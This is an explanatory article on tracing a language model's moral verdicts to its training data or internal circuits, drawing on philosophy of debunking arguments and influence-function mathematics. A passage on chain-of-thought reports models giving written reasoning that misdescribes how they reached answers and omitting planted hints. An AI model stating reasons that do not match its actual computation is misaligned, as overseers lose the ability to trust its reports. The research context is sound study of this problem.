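# Explaining an AI's Moral Verdicts by Its Training Data or by Its Internal Mechanisms

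## What are the two ways to explain a model's moral verdict?

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the possible next words of a text. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numbers until it predicts existing text well, then adjust them further so that it answers questions usefully. People now use such models for advice, content moderation and teaching, and in all three the models produce moral verdicts, which are judgments that an act is right, wrong, acceptable or unacceptable.

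Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, give a small example. A model receives the words "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" and may continue with "justified" rather than "wrong". The verdict is a matter of probabilities, and Liga and colleagues turn it into a single number. They add up the probability that the model gives to 14 approving words ("acceptable", "justified", "right" and so on) and subtract the total for 14 disapproving ones:

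$$S = \sum_{w \in \text{approving}} p(w \mid \text{prompt}) \;-\; \sum_{w \in \text{disapproving}} p(w \mid \text{prompt})$$

Explaining the verdict then means explaining why $S$ came out above zero for this sentence.

One way to explain the verdict is by the model's training. The model learned from particular texts, and perhaps later from people's ratings of its answers, and some of that material made "justified" a likely continuation. Training-data attribution estimates how much particular training examples contributed to a behaviour. The other way is to explain the verdict by the computation that runs when the model processes the sentence. Certain components responded to certain properties of the sentence, such as the theft or the dying child, and raised the probability of "justified". Mechanistic interpretability tries to find those components and determine what they respond to.

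Both explanations can be true of the same verdict, because training formed the components. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) distinguishes what a circuit computes from which data caused the circuit to form. The data explanation implies that a model trained in the same way but without the texts in question would give a lower $S$, though such a model may never have existed. The mechanistic explanation implies that the existing model would give a lower $S$ if someone removed or altered the component while the model processed the sentence.

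### How training sets the parameters

The numbers that training adjusts are the model's parameters, written together as $\theta$. During training the program takes a stretch of text, predicts each next token (a word or a piece of a word), and compares the prediction with the token that actually follows. The comparison yields a loss, which is high when the model gave the actual token a low probability:

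$$L(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(\text{next token} \mid \text{preceding tokens})$$

The gradient of the loss, $\nabla_\theta L$, gives the rate at which the loss would change with each parameter. For each batch of text, training moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. A novel that forgives a desperate thief and a law report in which a judge convicts one each slightly change a very large number of parameters. These changes add up in the same parameters, whose values don't show which texts changed them, so researchers have to estimate a text's influence and can't look it up.

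Models are trained in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes these stages for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining, the long first stage, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and other text. A shorter "midtraining" stage used 100 billion tokens selected to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. A third stage used 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the model's size, to accustom the model to long documents.

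Post-training follows pretraining and shapes how the model answers. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict example answers to example requests. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, each answer is scored, and training adjusts the parameters to make the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. The score can come from a program that checks a mathematical result, from human raters, or from another model that stands in for the raters. The distinction between the stages matters for moral verdicts because a philosopher's essay on theft influences the model through pretraining, while a rater's preference for a certain tone influences it through post-training.

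Any of these stages could have produced the model's continuation of the medicine sentence. The sentence resembles the Heinz dilemma, a standard case in moral psychology in which a man steals a drug to save his dying wife. The web text in a pretraining corpus very probably includes that dilemma and decades of commentary on it. But "justified" could equally come from many thousands of stories about desperate parents, or from post-training that made the model's answers more lenient. Comparing a base model (one that has had only the first stages) with its post-trained version can help separate these possibilities, so Liga and colleagues tested both.

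### How a trained model computes an answer

After training, the parameters stay fixed, and the model applies the same computation to every prompt. The model processes the prompt through a stack of layers, and after each layer it has a vector of numbers for each token, called the hidden state. In each layer, attention heads bring information from earlier tokens into the hidden state, and units called neurons process the information already there. The model computes its next-word probabilities from the last token's hidden state after the final layer.

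In the example, the last word is "morally", so any effect that the theft, the medicine and the child have on the verdict must reach that position. Attention heads carry information from one position to another, and researchers can trace this information. They look for directions, which are vectors in the space of hidden states that represent a property, such as harm. They also train a second, smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder, to approximate each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They call these learned directions features. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out one computation.

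Researchers test whether a component matters by interfering with it. Suppose a model approves of stealing medicine *for* a dying child and disapproves of stealing medicine *from* a dying child. The prompts differ in one word. In a procedure called patching, a researcher runs the model on the second prompt, replaces one attention head's output with the output it produced on the first, and checks whether $S$ rises. If it does, that head accounts for some of the difference between the two verdicts. Researchers can also remove a component's output (ablation) or add a direction to the hidden state (steering).

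A component that passes such a test still needs interpreting. Liga and colleagues point out that the medicine prompt is about morality, asks for a judgment of someone's conduct, and contains the word "morally". A head that changes the answer might respond to any of these. If it responds to judgments of conduct in general, it should work in much the same way on a prompt about a rude remark or a careless shortcut. The team's experiments on 14 models suggest that this is roughly true of the heads they found. A full mechanistic explanation therefore has to identify both the component and the property of the prompt that it responds to.

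### The reasons a model writes out

A user could also ask the model for its reasons, and it might reply that a child's life outweighs a pharmacist's property. That reply is also generated text, so the same questions about training and mechanism apply to it. If the reply comes after the word "justified", it cannot have caused that word. But when the model writes its reasoning first, a practice called chain-of-thought, it computes its answer from a prompt that includes the reasoning. The written reasons can then be part of the mechanism, though they need not be.

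In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call written reasoning faithful if it correctly describes the causes of the answer at some suitable level of abstraction. Their conditions are that changing the steps should change the answer, the conclusion should depend on the steps, and the account should leave out no critical cause. They add, with some qualification, that the steps should be sound reasoning. In one of their examples, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Analysis of its internals showed that it combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

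Other experiments plant a hint, such as a suggested answer, in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, two models from early 2025, acknowledged the hint in their written reasoning only about 25% and 39% of the time, respectively. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that such tests can overstate the problem, so the percentages are better taken as a sign that omissions are common than as a measured rate of unfaithfulness.

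A more direct check is to alter the reasoning itself. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) counts written reasoning as necessary only if altering it changes the answer. In the medicine case, the test would be to delete or negate the line about the child's life and let the model finish. If it still arrives at "justified", that line had little effect on the verdict. Findings on the faithfulness of written reasoning are mixed. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites some in which reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task, and others in which the model goes on writing long after its answer has settled. A model that can complete the medicine sentence in one word may not need to write anything first, which is some reason to expect its stated reasons to be less faithful here than in a long calculation.

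The gap also appears in moral questions. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six dilemmas, including the Heinz dilemma and a case of stolen food, and had other language models sort the responses by psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. About 86% of responses fell in the top two stages, where people appeal to abstract principles, compared with a typical human figure of around 20%. Some models argued at that level and then chose an action that fitted a lower stage. For most models, though, the reasoning and the chosen action were associated (a Cramér's V of 0.61, where 1 is perfect association). This doesn't show that the reasoning caused the choice, since the same training process could have produced both with no link between them.

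### Scores on moral tests

A high score on a set of moral questions means that a model's verdicts often match some reference, usually the majority view of human annotators, but it doesn't explain why they match. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) compared the verdicts of three models with those of human annotators on 500 items from ETHICS, a widely used set of moral scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each agreed with the human majority on 88 to 89% of items. But when annotators and models also had to pick the principles behind a verdict of wrongness, such as harm, honesty or respect, their choices overlapped by only 0.35, where 1 would mean identical choices.

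That figure is better than it looks, because the human annotators overlapped with one another at only 0.42. More notably, the three leading models overlapped with one another at 0.69, so they share a pattern of grounds that people do not. However, the study covers only stated grounds, which Machidon and colleagues explicitly do not treat as evidence of what caused the verdicts.

In an interview with UAB Reporter (2026) about a *Nature* paper he wrote with Google DeepMind researchers and others, the philosopher Joshua May distinguishes moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Models have absorbed most published test questions and the commentary on them, so a good score may reflect recall. Answers can also change with the question's format. In one case the paper cites, models gave opposite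 answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, likewise argue that existing evaluations may be inadequate for judging moral reasoning.

It is difficult to tell whether a model reasons about a moral problem or reproduces patterns from its training data. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the "facsimile problem", a term it takes from a roadmap for testing moral competence. A test score alone cannot show which of the two the model did with the medicine sentence. Evidence about the training texts, or about the components that produced the verdict, is at least relevant.

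### How much of the record is open

The causes of a verdict matter to anyone deciding whether to rely on it. An account of those causes may give some reason to accept the verdict (a vindicating account) or to doubt it (a debunking account). Philosophers have long argued about the causes of human moral beliefs in this way, usually with little evidence. Nobody can raise the same person twice, once with a certain book and once without it, or switch off a few brain cells during one thought and then restore them. Both kinds of experiment are possible in principle with a language model. Developers can store every training text in the order it was used and retrain the model without some of them, and anyone with the model's parameters can alter a component and rerun the prompt.

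Only a few models have a complete training record. Ettinger and colleagues released the data, code and intermediate versions of Olmo 3 for every stage of training. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes models, used six base models whose parameters anyone can download. Only three, OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and the Swiss model Apertus, had known training data and saved versions from each step of post-training.

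Large companies disclose much less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers and found that training data was among the subjects they were least open about. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the index had also changed its questions and added companies, so greater secrecy may not explain the whole fall.

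European law now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) is meant to provide only a "common minimal baseline". The AI Accountability Lab, a research group, grades the published summaries from A+ to F in its *GPAI Training Transparency*. The summary for Apertus received an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. On the same two measures, OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra received a C+ and a D+, and Anthropic's summary for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 received a C and a D+. The group found no summary for 46 other models that appeared to need one.

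Even an excellent summary of a corpus leaves out too much detail for anyone to retrain a model from it. When a model's parameters are public but its training data are not, outside researchers can study its mechanism directly but can only make informed guesses about the texts behind it. When a company offers a model only as an online service, researchers usually have neither the parameters nor the data, and must reason from smaller open models that may have reached the same verdict in a different way.

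## When does an account of a verdict's causes count in its favour?

Suppose a researcher knew every text that led a model to call stealing the medicine justified, and every component that raised the probability of the word "justified". The researcher could then explain the verdict, but it is a separate question whether the explanation would give anyone a new reason to accept or doubt it. Philosophers disagree about the same question for human beliefs.

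In an early example, the Greek thinker Xenophanes remarked that if horses could paint, they would paint gods that looked like horses. Srinivasan, in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, points out that this suggests the Greeks would have believed in human-looking gods whatever the gods were like, though it doesn't show that the gods look unlike humans. Srinivasan calls this defect "alethic indifference", meaning that the belief comes from a cause that nobody has independent reason to expect to produce true beliefs on that subject.

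### Distant causes and near causes

The best-known modern arguments of this kind appeal to evolution. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, begins with judgments that people make across many cultures, such as that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that someone who has treated them well deserves good treatment in return. Creatures with the opposite tendencies would have left fewer descendants. Street argues that earlier animals inherited simpler tendencies to feel that something was called for, and that the capacity for reflective judgment developed later, building on these tendencies. She doesn't claim that anyone inherits a finished judgment.

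Street's target is realism about value, the view that some things are good or right independently of all our evaluative attitudes. A realist has to say how natural selection relates to those independent truths. If there is no relation, most of our evaluative judgments are probably mistaken, because a force unconnected with the truth did so much to shape them. If there is a relation, selection must have favoured ancestors who could grasp moral truths, a claim Street rejects on scientific grounds. She recommends the view that moral truth depends on human attitudes, which can avoid the dilemma.

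Richard Joyce drew a more sweeping conclusion in 2006. According to Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, he argued that the best evolutionary explanation of our moral beliefs doesn't presuppose that any of them is true, so any true one would be true by luck, like a true belief about history that came from swallowing a pill. Dale and Saad (2024) give a version of the pill case in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*. A man believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that someone gave him a pill designed to make him believe it. Baobabs may still be native to Australia, but he no longer has any justification for thinking so.

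Joshua Greene's argument concerns causes much closer to the judgment. Many people accept diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but reject pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop it, which would also kill one to save five. Greene's experiments suggest that the second reaction comes from a fast, automatic system heavily influenced by emotion. He argues that this system's rules of thumb suited the small groups our ancestors lived in but are unreliable for modern problems. He therefore gives little weight to intuitions that forbid an act despite its better consequences, and favours utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences alone.

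Street and Joyce cite causes that operated long before anyone made a moral judgment, while Greene cites a process that occurs during the judgment. Similarly, training data is a distant cause of a model's verdict, and the circuit that raises the probability of "justified" is a near one.

Training data is only loosely parallel to natural selection, however, because a corpus consists of sentences, many of which give reasons. Pretraining does look indifferent to truth in Srinivasan's sense, since the loss falls when the model predicts the next word correctly, whether or not the text is right about theft. But copying can pass on knowledge if the source had it. *Vindicating Reasons* (Longworth 2021) takes a case from the historian Eric Hobsbawm. In a community in the Peruvian Andes, older men have shown boys the boundaries of certain disputed lands in every generation since the late sixteenth century.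 If the first of them knew that the land was theirs, and each generation passed this on reliably, the present members know it too, even though the boys would presumably have believed false boundaries just as readily. The question about a corpus is therefore whether the people who wrote it had good grounds for what they said about cases like the medicine, and whether training preserved the connection between those grounds and the model's verdicts.

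There is also a doubt about the near causes. Philosophers call an account of how a belief or practice came about a genealogy, and Queloz (2022), in *Genealogy, Evaluation, and Engineering*, defines one as a developmental narrative, which may be documented, conjectural or openly fictional. A description of a model's attention heads contains no development at all, so it isn't a genealogy. For debunking, this turns out to matter little. Kumar and May reduce such arguments to two premises:

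1. A class of beliefs rests mainly on a certain process.
2. That process is epistemically defective (it is unreliable, for example, or insensitive to evidence).

If both premises hold, the beliefs are unjustified. Neither premise is about the past, and a process running now is the most direct candidate for the basis of a judgment.

The second premise often depends on history, though. To show that a reaction is unreliable, Greene needs the claim that the brain system producing it evolved for different conditions, because identifying the brain region isn't enough. Likewise, a researcher who finds an attention head that responds to the word "child" doesn't yet know whether it is a good guide. It would help to learn whether the head formed on texts that weigh children's interests against other things or on advertisements that use children to win sympathy.

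### Accounts that vindicate

An account of where a view came from can count in its favour. Bernard Williams called such accounts "vindicatory", but he used the word in two senses, which Longworth separates. In 2000 Williams applied it to changes of outlook. The history of a change is vindicatory if the people who held the earlier view had reason to recognise the later one as an improvement. He doubted that the rise of liberalism qualifies, because liberals didn't prevail by winning an argument with defenders of the old order, who didn't share an aim that liberal ideas served better. In 2002 he used a simpler test, which was whether a person who comes to understand where a value came from can respect it as much as before.

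The 2000 sense applies quite naturally to post-training. Suppose a base model continues the medicine sentence with "wrong" and the post-trained version continues it with "justified". If the base model already ranked saving a life above protecting property on many other prompts, post-training made this verdict consistent with the rest, which looks like an improvement by a standard that already existed. If the verdict changed only because raters preferred lenient answers, the change has no such support.

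David Wiggins set a stricter standard. He held that an explanation vindicates a belief if it shows that the belief arose because there was no real alternative to it for anyone who understood the matter. He thought that beliefs about arithmetic allow such explanations, and that anyone who believes in objective moral truth must expect some moral beliefs to allow them too. For example, a pupil believes that 7 + 5 = 12 because she started at seven and counted on five places: 8, 9, 10, 11, 12. Anyone who explains her belief by following the count also arrives at 12, and so can't give the explanation and then deny the belief. If she had said 13, the explanation would have to include a mistake, and the explainer could reject her answer.

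The medicine verdict doesn't reach this standard. An explainer might say that the child will die without the medicine, that the owner can replace it, and that a life matters more than replaceable goods. A reader can accept each step and still not accept the conclusion, because the prompt leaves out whether the thief could have paid and whether another patient was waiting for the same medicine. A verdict on a more extreme case, such as that it is wrong to torture a child for fun, comes closer, since most people can find nothing else to think.

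Even then, the match with arithmetic is imperfect. Someone with no opinion about 7 + 5 can form one by counting. Wiggins held that a person who understands a vindicating explanation must share the belief, and in the moral case this may mean that the explanation works only for people who already agree. Longworth adds that being unable to disbelieve something does not make it true. People find many of the judgments on Street's list hard to reject, and she explains this by natural selection. So if any moral verdicts meet Wiggins's standard, they are probably ones on which nobody needs a model's advice.

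A more modest kind of vindication appeals to the needs a practice serves. Queloz uses Williams's account of truthfulness as his example. People need information about the risks and opportunities around them. If everyone told the truth only when it benefited them, nobody could rely on what others said, so a society has good reason to raise people who value truth for its own sake. Learning of this humble origin gives nobody a reason to stop valuing truth. Queloz (2018), in *How genealogies can affect the space of reasons*, finds the same method in E. J. Craig's work on the concept of knowledge and in Miranda Fricker's development of it. Each philosopher starts from a simplified model of human life with a few basic needs, then asks what practice would meet them.

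This kind of account supports practices more readily than single verdicts. It might support a rule of property with an exception for emergencies, since people need both secure possessions and rescue. It would support the medicine verdict only if the case falls under the exception. Since these needs are people's and not the model's, the model's verdict also gains support only if training passed the practice on to the model more or less intact. Queloz allows that a practice's origins may give no reason either to prefer it to its rivals or to drop it, and he doesn't regard that as a fault in the practice.

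### Four demands, tested on the medicine verdict

An account of a verdict's causes can go wrong at several points, and four demands cover most of them. The points come from separate arguments by Kumar and May, Regina Rini, Nicholas Smyth (to whom Queloz replies) and Longworth, but the grouping is this reference's own.

1. The cause cited is a main basis of the judgment.
2. That cause is sensitive to what matters morally in the case.
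3. The conditions that held when the judgment or practice arose still hold.
4. The account leaves out no relevant reasons.

Someone who wants to debunk a verdict also has to identify the verdict's main basis and take other reasons into account, but then argues that the basis is insensitive or out of date.

Kumar and May object to sweeping debunking arguments by requiring that an influence be a main basis for the beliefs it is supposed to discredit. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong had cast doubt on moral intuitions because the order and wording of a question, which are plainly irrelevant to right and wrong, can affect them. But in most of the studies he cited, changing the order or wording had no effect or shifted the average response slightly while leaving it on the same side of the scale. Kumar and May repeatedly find that influences strong enough to be a main basis for a large class of beliefs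 tend to be respectable, while clearly disreputable influences tend to be weak.

On the medicine prompt, we can check the demand by measurement. Suppose $S$, the probability of approval minus that of disapproval, is 0.40. If removing one head's output lowers $S$ to 0.37, that head is a minor influence, however silly or admirable the property it responds to. If $S$ falls below zero, the head is at least a necessary part of what produced the verdict. Training data presents the same trade-off that Kumar and May describe. Everything written about desperate parents could well be a main basis of the verdict, but it is so mixed that it is hard to call sound or unsound. A handful of manipulative fund-raising letters is easy to condemn but probably changed $S$ very little.

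Sensitivity is harder, because no measurement settles what a verdict ought to be sensitive to. Rini, quoted in the lecture notes *Debunking Arguments*, observes that nobody can say a process fails to track moral truth without making some moral judgments. The notes illustrate this with an argument based on the philosopher Peter Singer's work. The argument is that many people judge it worse to let a nearby child drown than a distant one, that distance explains the difference in judgment, and that distance is morally irrelevant, so at least one of the two judgments is mistaken. The claim that distance is irrelevant is a moral premise. The notes report that later research found the empirical premise, that distance explains the difference, to be false, so the argument fails even for someone who accepts the moral premise.

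In the medicine sentence, researchers can replace "dying" with "slightly unwell", or "medicine" with "sweets", and check whether $S$ falls, as almost everyone would agree it should. They can also change the thief's name, and almost everyone would agree that $S$ should not change. But suppose $S$ is higher when the dying child is the thief's own than when the child is a stranger's. Someone who believes in special duties to family will count this as sensitivity, while a strict impartialist will count it as bias. They can agree on every fact about the mechanism and still disagree about whether it vindicates the verdict.

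Smyth's demand for continuity concerns inferences from what a practice was originally for to what it does now. Philip Kitcher had explained morality by its usefulness in groups of 50 to 150 people, where everyone expects to meet everyone else again. Smyth objected that modern societies are not like that, so nothing follows about what morality does today. He also expected that conditions general enough to hold both then and now would be too general to explain why morality arose. Queloz accepts the demand but replies that some genealogies can meet it. Craig's and Williams's models isolate needs, such as the need for information or cooperation, that are present in any human society rather than only in a particular period. An inference from such a model to the present is legitimate if the model is good.

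A corpus contains texts from many periods and places, and some writers who discuss stolen medicine may assume that a single druggist sets his own price and that there is no hospital or public insurance. A verdict learned from their texts could be reasonable in their setting but poor advice for someone who lives near an emergency department. Following Queloz's reply, one could say that the model learned a more general lesson, that urgent need takes priority over replaceable goods. That lesson still holds, but it explains less about why the model approved of theft specifically.

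A second problem of continuity with models is that post-training may have changed how a model uses what it learned in pretraining, so that texts which once affected its verdicts no longer do. An experiment on the finished model largely avoids this problem, because it alters a component that the model now uses to produce its answer.

Longworth points out that a genealogy can draw only on reasons that were available to people before they held the belief, and he sees no ground for assuming that all reasons are of this kind. So a belief isn't automatically undermined when a genealogy fails to vindicate it. Suppose researchers trace the medicine verdict to texts containing no decent argument for it, and to a circuit that reacts to little more than "child" near "dying". The model's verdict then has a poor basis, but there may still be excellent reasons why taking the medicine is justified. A user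 who knows those reasons can go on believing that it is, but the model's agreement no longer supports her belief.

### Can origins bear on truth at all?

Many philosophers have held that judging a belief by its origins is a mistake. Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel named it the "genetic fallacy" in 1934, and Srinivasan defines it as the false supposition that a belief's origin in general entails its truth or falsity. Hans Reichenbach likewise separated how people discover a theory from what justifies it. According to Srinivasan, he seems to have drawn this distinction in response to the Nazis, who condemned theories, including his own, for their "Jewish origin". Similarly, a moral verdict is not false just because a model learned it from an internet forum.

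The usual reply is that debunking arguments concern whether a belief is justified, and leave open whether it is true. Queloz adds that some facts about origins are relevant, and that the fallacy lies in reasoning from those that aren't. A decision that claims authority from a vote loses that authority if the vote never took place. How much the origins of a model's verdict matter depends largely on how someone uses it. A user who has worked through the arguments about the medicine herself has little need to know where the model's answer came from, but one who takes the model's word for it is treating it as a witness and needs to know how reliable it is.

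Srinivasan accepts that reply but doubts debunkers can say what is wrong with a contingent origin. She thinks their best attempt is to call beliefs with such origins unsafe, meaning that the same method could easily have led to false ones. She tests this on her own feminism. A critic says that with a different education she would have believed the opposite. She answers that her method was reflection on women's experiences, and that someone brought up on patriarchal ideas used a different and worse method. Nobody can decide whether these are the same method without already having a view on which beliefs amount to knowledge. The debunker's own principles about knowledge also have contingent origins, so the argument casts doubt on its own premises.

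Her argument affects how we should interpret retraining tests. Suppose that a model trained without any novels about desperate parents continues the medicine sentence with "wrong". This would show that the original verdict depended on the novels, but it wouldn't by itself count against the verdict. A model trained on false sums might say that 7 + 5 = 13, and that would be no reason to doubt that the answer is 12. Someone still has to judge whether the novels were a good source on the subject. Srinivasan thinks that people who claim moral knowledge must believe they were lucky in the influences that formed them, much as anyone born after Darwin is luckier than the theologian William Paley, who mistook the appearance of design in nature for real design. A user who trusts a model's verdict makes a similar assumption about the model's training data.

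### The circularity objection

If every assessment of a cause needs a moral premise, the premise needs support too. Rini argues that this leads to a regress, because the judgment used to assess a psychological cause has its own psychological cause, which someone must then assess, and so on. Vindication is open to a similar charge of circularity. A researcher might assume that a child's life outweighs property, find a component that responds to the danger to the child's life, and conclude that the model's verdict is well founded, when she had assumed almost all of that verdict at the start.

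*Debunking Arguments* holds that Rini's objection succeeds but invites readers to refute it. Yeo (2020), in *Defusing the Regress Challenge to Debunking Arguments*, argues that debunkers can meet it. Kumar and May's practical standard, which seems right for most purposes, is that the moral premise must be more plausible than the beliefs under attack. Their example is the possibility that racial bias affects judgments of criminal guilt. The premise that race is irrelevant to guilt is far more plausible than the disputed judgments, so debunkers can use it without first settling all of ethics.

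Vindication can work the same way if researchers test a mechanism on easy cases before relying on it in a hard one. They might confirm that a component responds to serious harm across hundreds of prompts on which nobody disagrees, and then find that it also drives the medicine verdict. This would give the verdict some support without assuming that it is correct. The support is limited because the medicine case sets harm against property, and a component that detects harm perfectly may still give it the wrong weight.

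Debunking a verdict is easier than vindicating it. Showing that the verdict rests mainly on the thief's name or on word order can be enough to undermine it, because almost everyone accepts that these are irrelevant. To vindicate it, someone has to say which considerations are relevant and roughly how much each should count, and people disagree about both.

### Inherited values and self-reports

Models learn from people, so even a model that learns well can pick up distortions in human moral judgment. Leading models agree closely with human annotators on everyday moral scenarios, but that agreement doesn't rule out distortions that both share. Dale and Saad consider the consequences for the problem of ensuring that highly capable AI systems act on appropriate values (the alignment problem). Many technical proposals take human preferences as the target. Dale and Saad imagine an engineer with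 misleading evidence that evolution has left human values deeply and irreparably mistaken. Even though her values are correct, it seems wrong for her to build them into the system. Telling the system to follow whichever moral theory is true wouldn't solve her problem, because choosing that target is itself a value judgment, and her evidence casts doubt on all value judgments.

Developers can accommodate narrower arguments more easily. If evolutionary considerations undermine only our beliefs about retribution, or about the special standing of human beings, developers could try to correct those beliefs or keep the system away from decisions that depend on them. Dale and Saad consider it extremely controversial whether evolutionary debunking arguments are sound. They hold that the arguments still matter for alignment, because they may affect how confident anyone should be in a moral view, and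 because an AI system might change its own values after encountering such an argument.

Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, suggest using data attribution to vindicate or debunk a model's statements about its own states, such as "I am in pain", rather than its moral verdicts. They ask whether such statements could ever be evidence that the model has those states. They propose to train a model on questions about itself whose answers researchers already know, and then to ask it about pain or desire. Influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change without certain training examples, could then help to show where its answers came from. It would count in the answers' favour if they depended largely on the training in self-description, and against them if they depended heavily on science fiction about conscious machines.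 Perez and Long also suggest looking inside the model for states that correspond to its reports, and expect that in the near term such work will mostly expose unreliable reports rather than confirm reliable ones.

They describe a set of experiments but report no results. Their method is also harder to apply to moral verdicts. Researchers can check some of a model's statements about itself against known facts, such as which kinds of input it accepts, but they have no comparable answer key for disputed moral questions. The source of a text also matters differently in the two cases. A science-fiction writer had no access to the internal states of a model built decades later, so a self-report that imitates the story is worthless as evidence of those states. But a novelist who wrote about a parent stealing medicine may have understood the moral problem as well as any philosopher, so tracing a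 model's verdict to the novel wouldn't show that the verdict had a bad basis.

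## How is a verdict traced to training data, and how reliable is the trace?

The effect of a training example $z$ on a verdict is the change in the approval score $S$ that would follow from training without it. If $\theta^*$ stands for the parameters of the actual model and $\theta_{-z}$ for those of the retrained one, this is

$$\Delta S(z) = S(\theta_{-z}) - S(\theta^*)$$

If the model gives the medicine sentence an $S$ of 0.40 and would give it 0.35 without a particular novel in its training data, the novel's "leave-one-out" effect is −0.05. Researchers can measure this effect directly by retraining the model without the novel, but they would need a complete training run for each example. They use training-data attribution to try to estimate the effect without those runs.

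### The influence function

The best-known estimate, the influence function, comes from robust statistics, which studies how far a few unusual data points can distort a result. It calculates how fast the verdict responds to a very slight change in the weight of one training example, then extrapolates to removing that example. In *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) set out the derivation and credit Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang with reviving the method for deep learning in 2017.

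Suppose that training finds the parameters with the lowest average loss over $n$ examples. Give one of them, $z$, an extra weight $\varepsilon$:

$$\theta_\varepsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, z_i) + \varepsilon\, L(\theta, z)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0$ this is the ordinary model. Every example already has a weight of $1/n$, so $\varepsilon = -1/n$ cancels $z$ completely. At the lowest point of a smooth loss the gradient is zero:

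$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta L(\theta_\varepsilon, z_i) + \varepsilon\, \nabla_\theta L(\theta_\varepsilon, z) = 0$$

This has to stay true as $\varepsilon$ changes, so the derivative of the left side with respect to $\varepsilon$ is also zero. At $\varepsilon = 0$ that gives

$$H\, \frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla_\theta L(\theta^*, z) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(\theta^*, z)$$

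Here $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by the gradient of $S$ converts the movement of the parameters into a change in the verdict, and multiplying by $-1/n$ converts the rate of change into an estimate for removal:

$$\Delta S(z) \approx \frac{1}{n}\; \nabla_\theta S(\theta^*)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(\theta^*, z)$$

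The factor on the right is the gradient of the training example. Training on the example pushes the parameters against this gradient, so removing the example moves them back along it. The inverse Hessian determines how far they move. They move little in directions where the average loss curves steeply, because the other examples keep them in place, and further in directions where it is flat. The factor on the left is the gradient of the verdict, which measures how much this movement changes $S$. A text about medicine scores near zero if it moves only parameters that have no effect on the verdict.

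### Five ratings

A very small case shows how well the estimate works. Five people rate an act as 0 (wrong) or 1 (acceptable), and their ratings are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. A model with a single parameter $m$ fits them by minimising the squared error $L(m, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}(m - y)^2$, so $m$ settles at the mean, 0.6. Treat $m$ as the verdict. Its gradient is then 1, the second derivative of the loss is also 1, and the gradient of a rating of 1 is $0.6 - 1 = -0.4$. For removing one such rating, the formula gives

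$$\tfrac{1}{5} \times 1 \times 1 \times (-0.4) = -0.08$$

The four remaining ratings in fact have a mean of 0.5, a change of −0.10. For a group, the usual estimate is the sum of the single scores, and the gap widens quickly:

| Ratings of 1 removed | Estimated change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| one | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| two | −0.16 | −0.27 |
| three | −0.24 | −0.60 |

The estimate falls short because the formula uses the curvature from all five ratings, each of which supplies a fifth. Removing three leaves only 0.4 of the original curvature, so the other two constrain $m$ less than half as strongly as all five did. Dividing −0.24 by 0.4 gives exactly −0.60. Removing one rating leaves 0.8 of the curvature, and dividing −0.08 by 0.8 gives −0.10.

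A language model may have learned from thousands of stories about desperate parents. Removing any one of them would change very little, because the rest support the same verdict, so each story gets a tiny score. Someone reading the list could miss that the stories together may be the verdict's main basis. Adding up the scores helps, but the sum can still understate the stories' combined effect. The stories may be a very small share of the corpus but supply most of the evidence on this one question, as the three ratings of 1 did.

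### Making the calculation feasible

The derivation assumes that training stopped at a true minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers usually stop earlier, and the loss of a neural network can be flat or curve downwards in places, so $H$ may have no usable inverse. The standard remedy is to replace $H$ with the Gauss-Newton matrix, a related matrix with no downward curvature, and add a small constant to its diagonal so that an inverse always exists. But *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that such remedies move the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect it was meant to measure.

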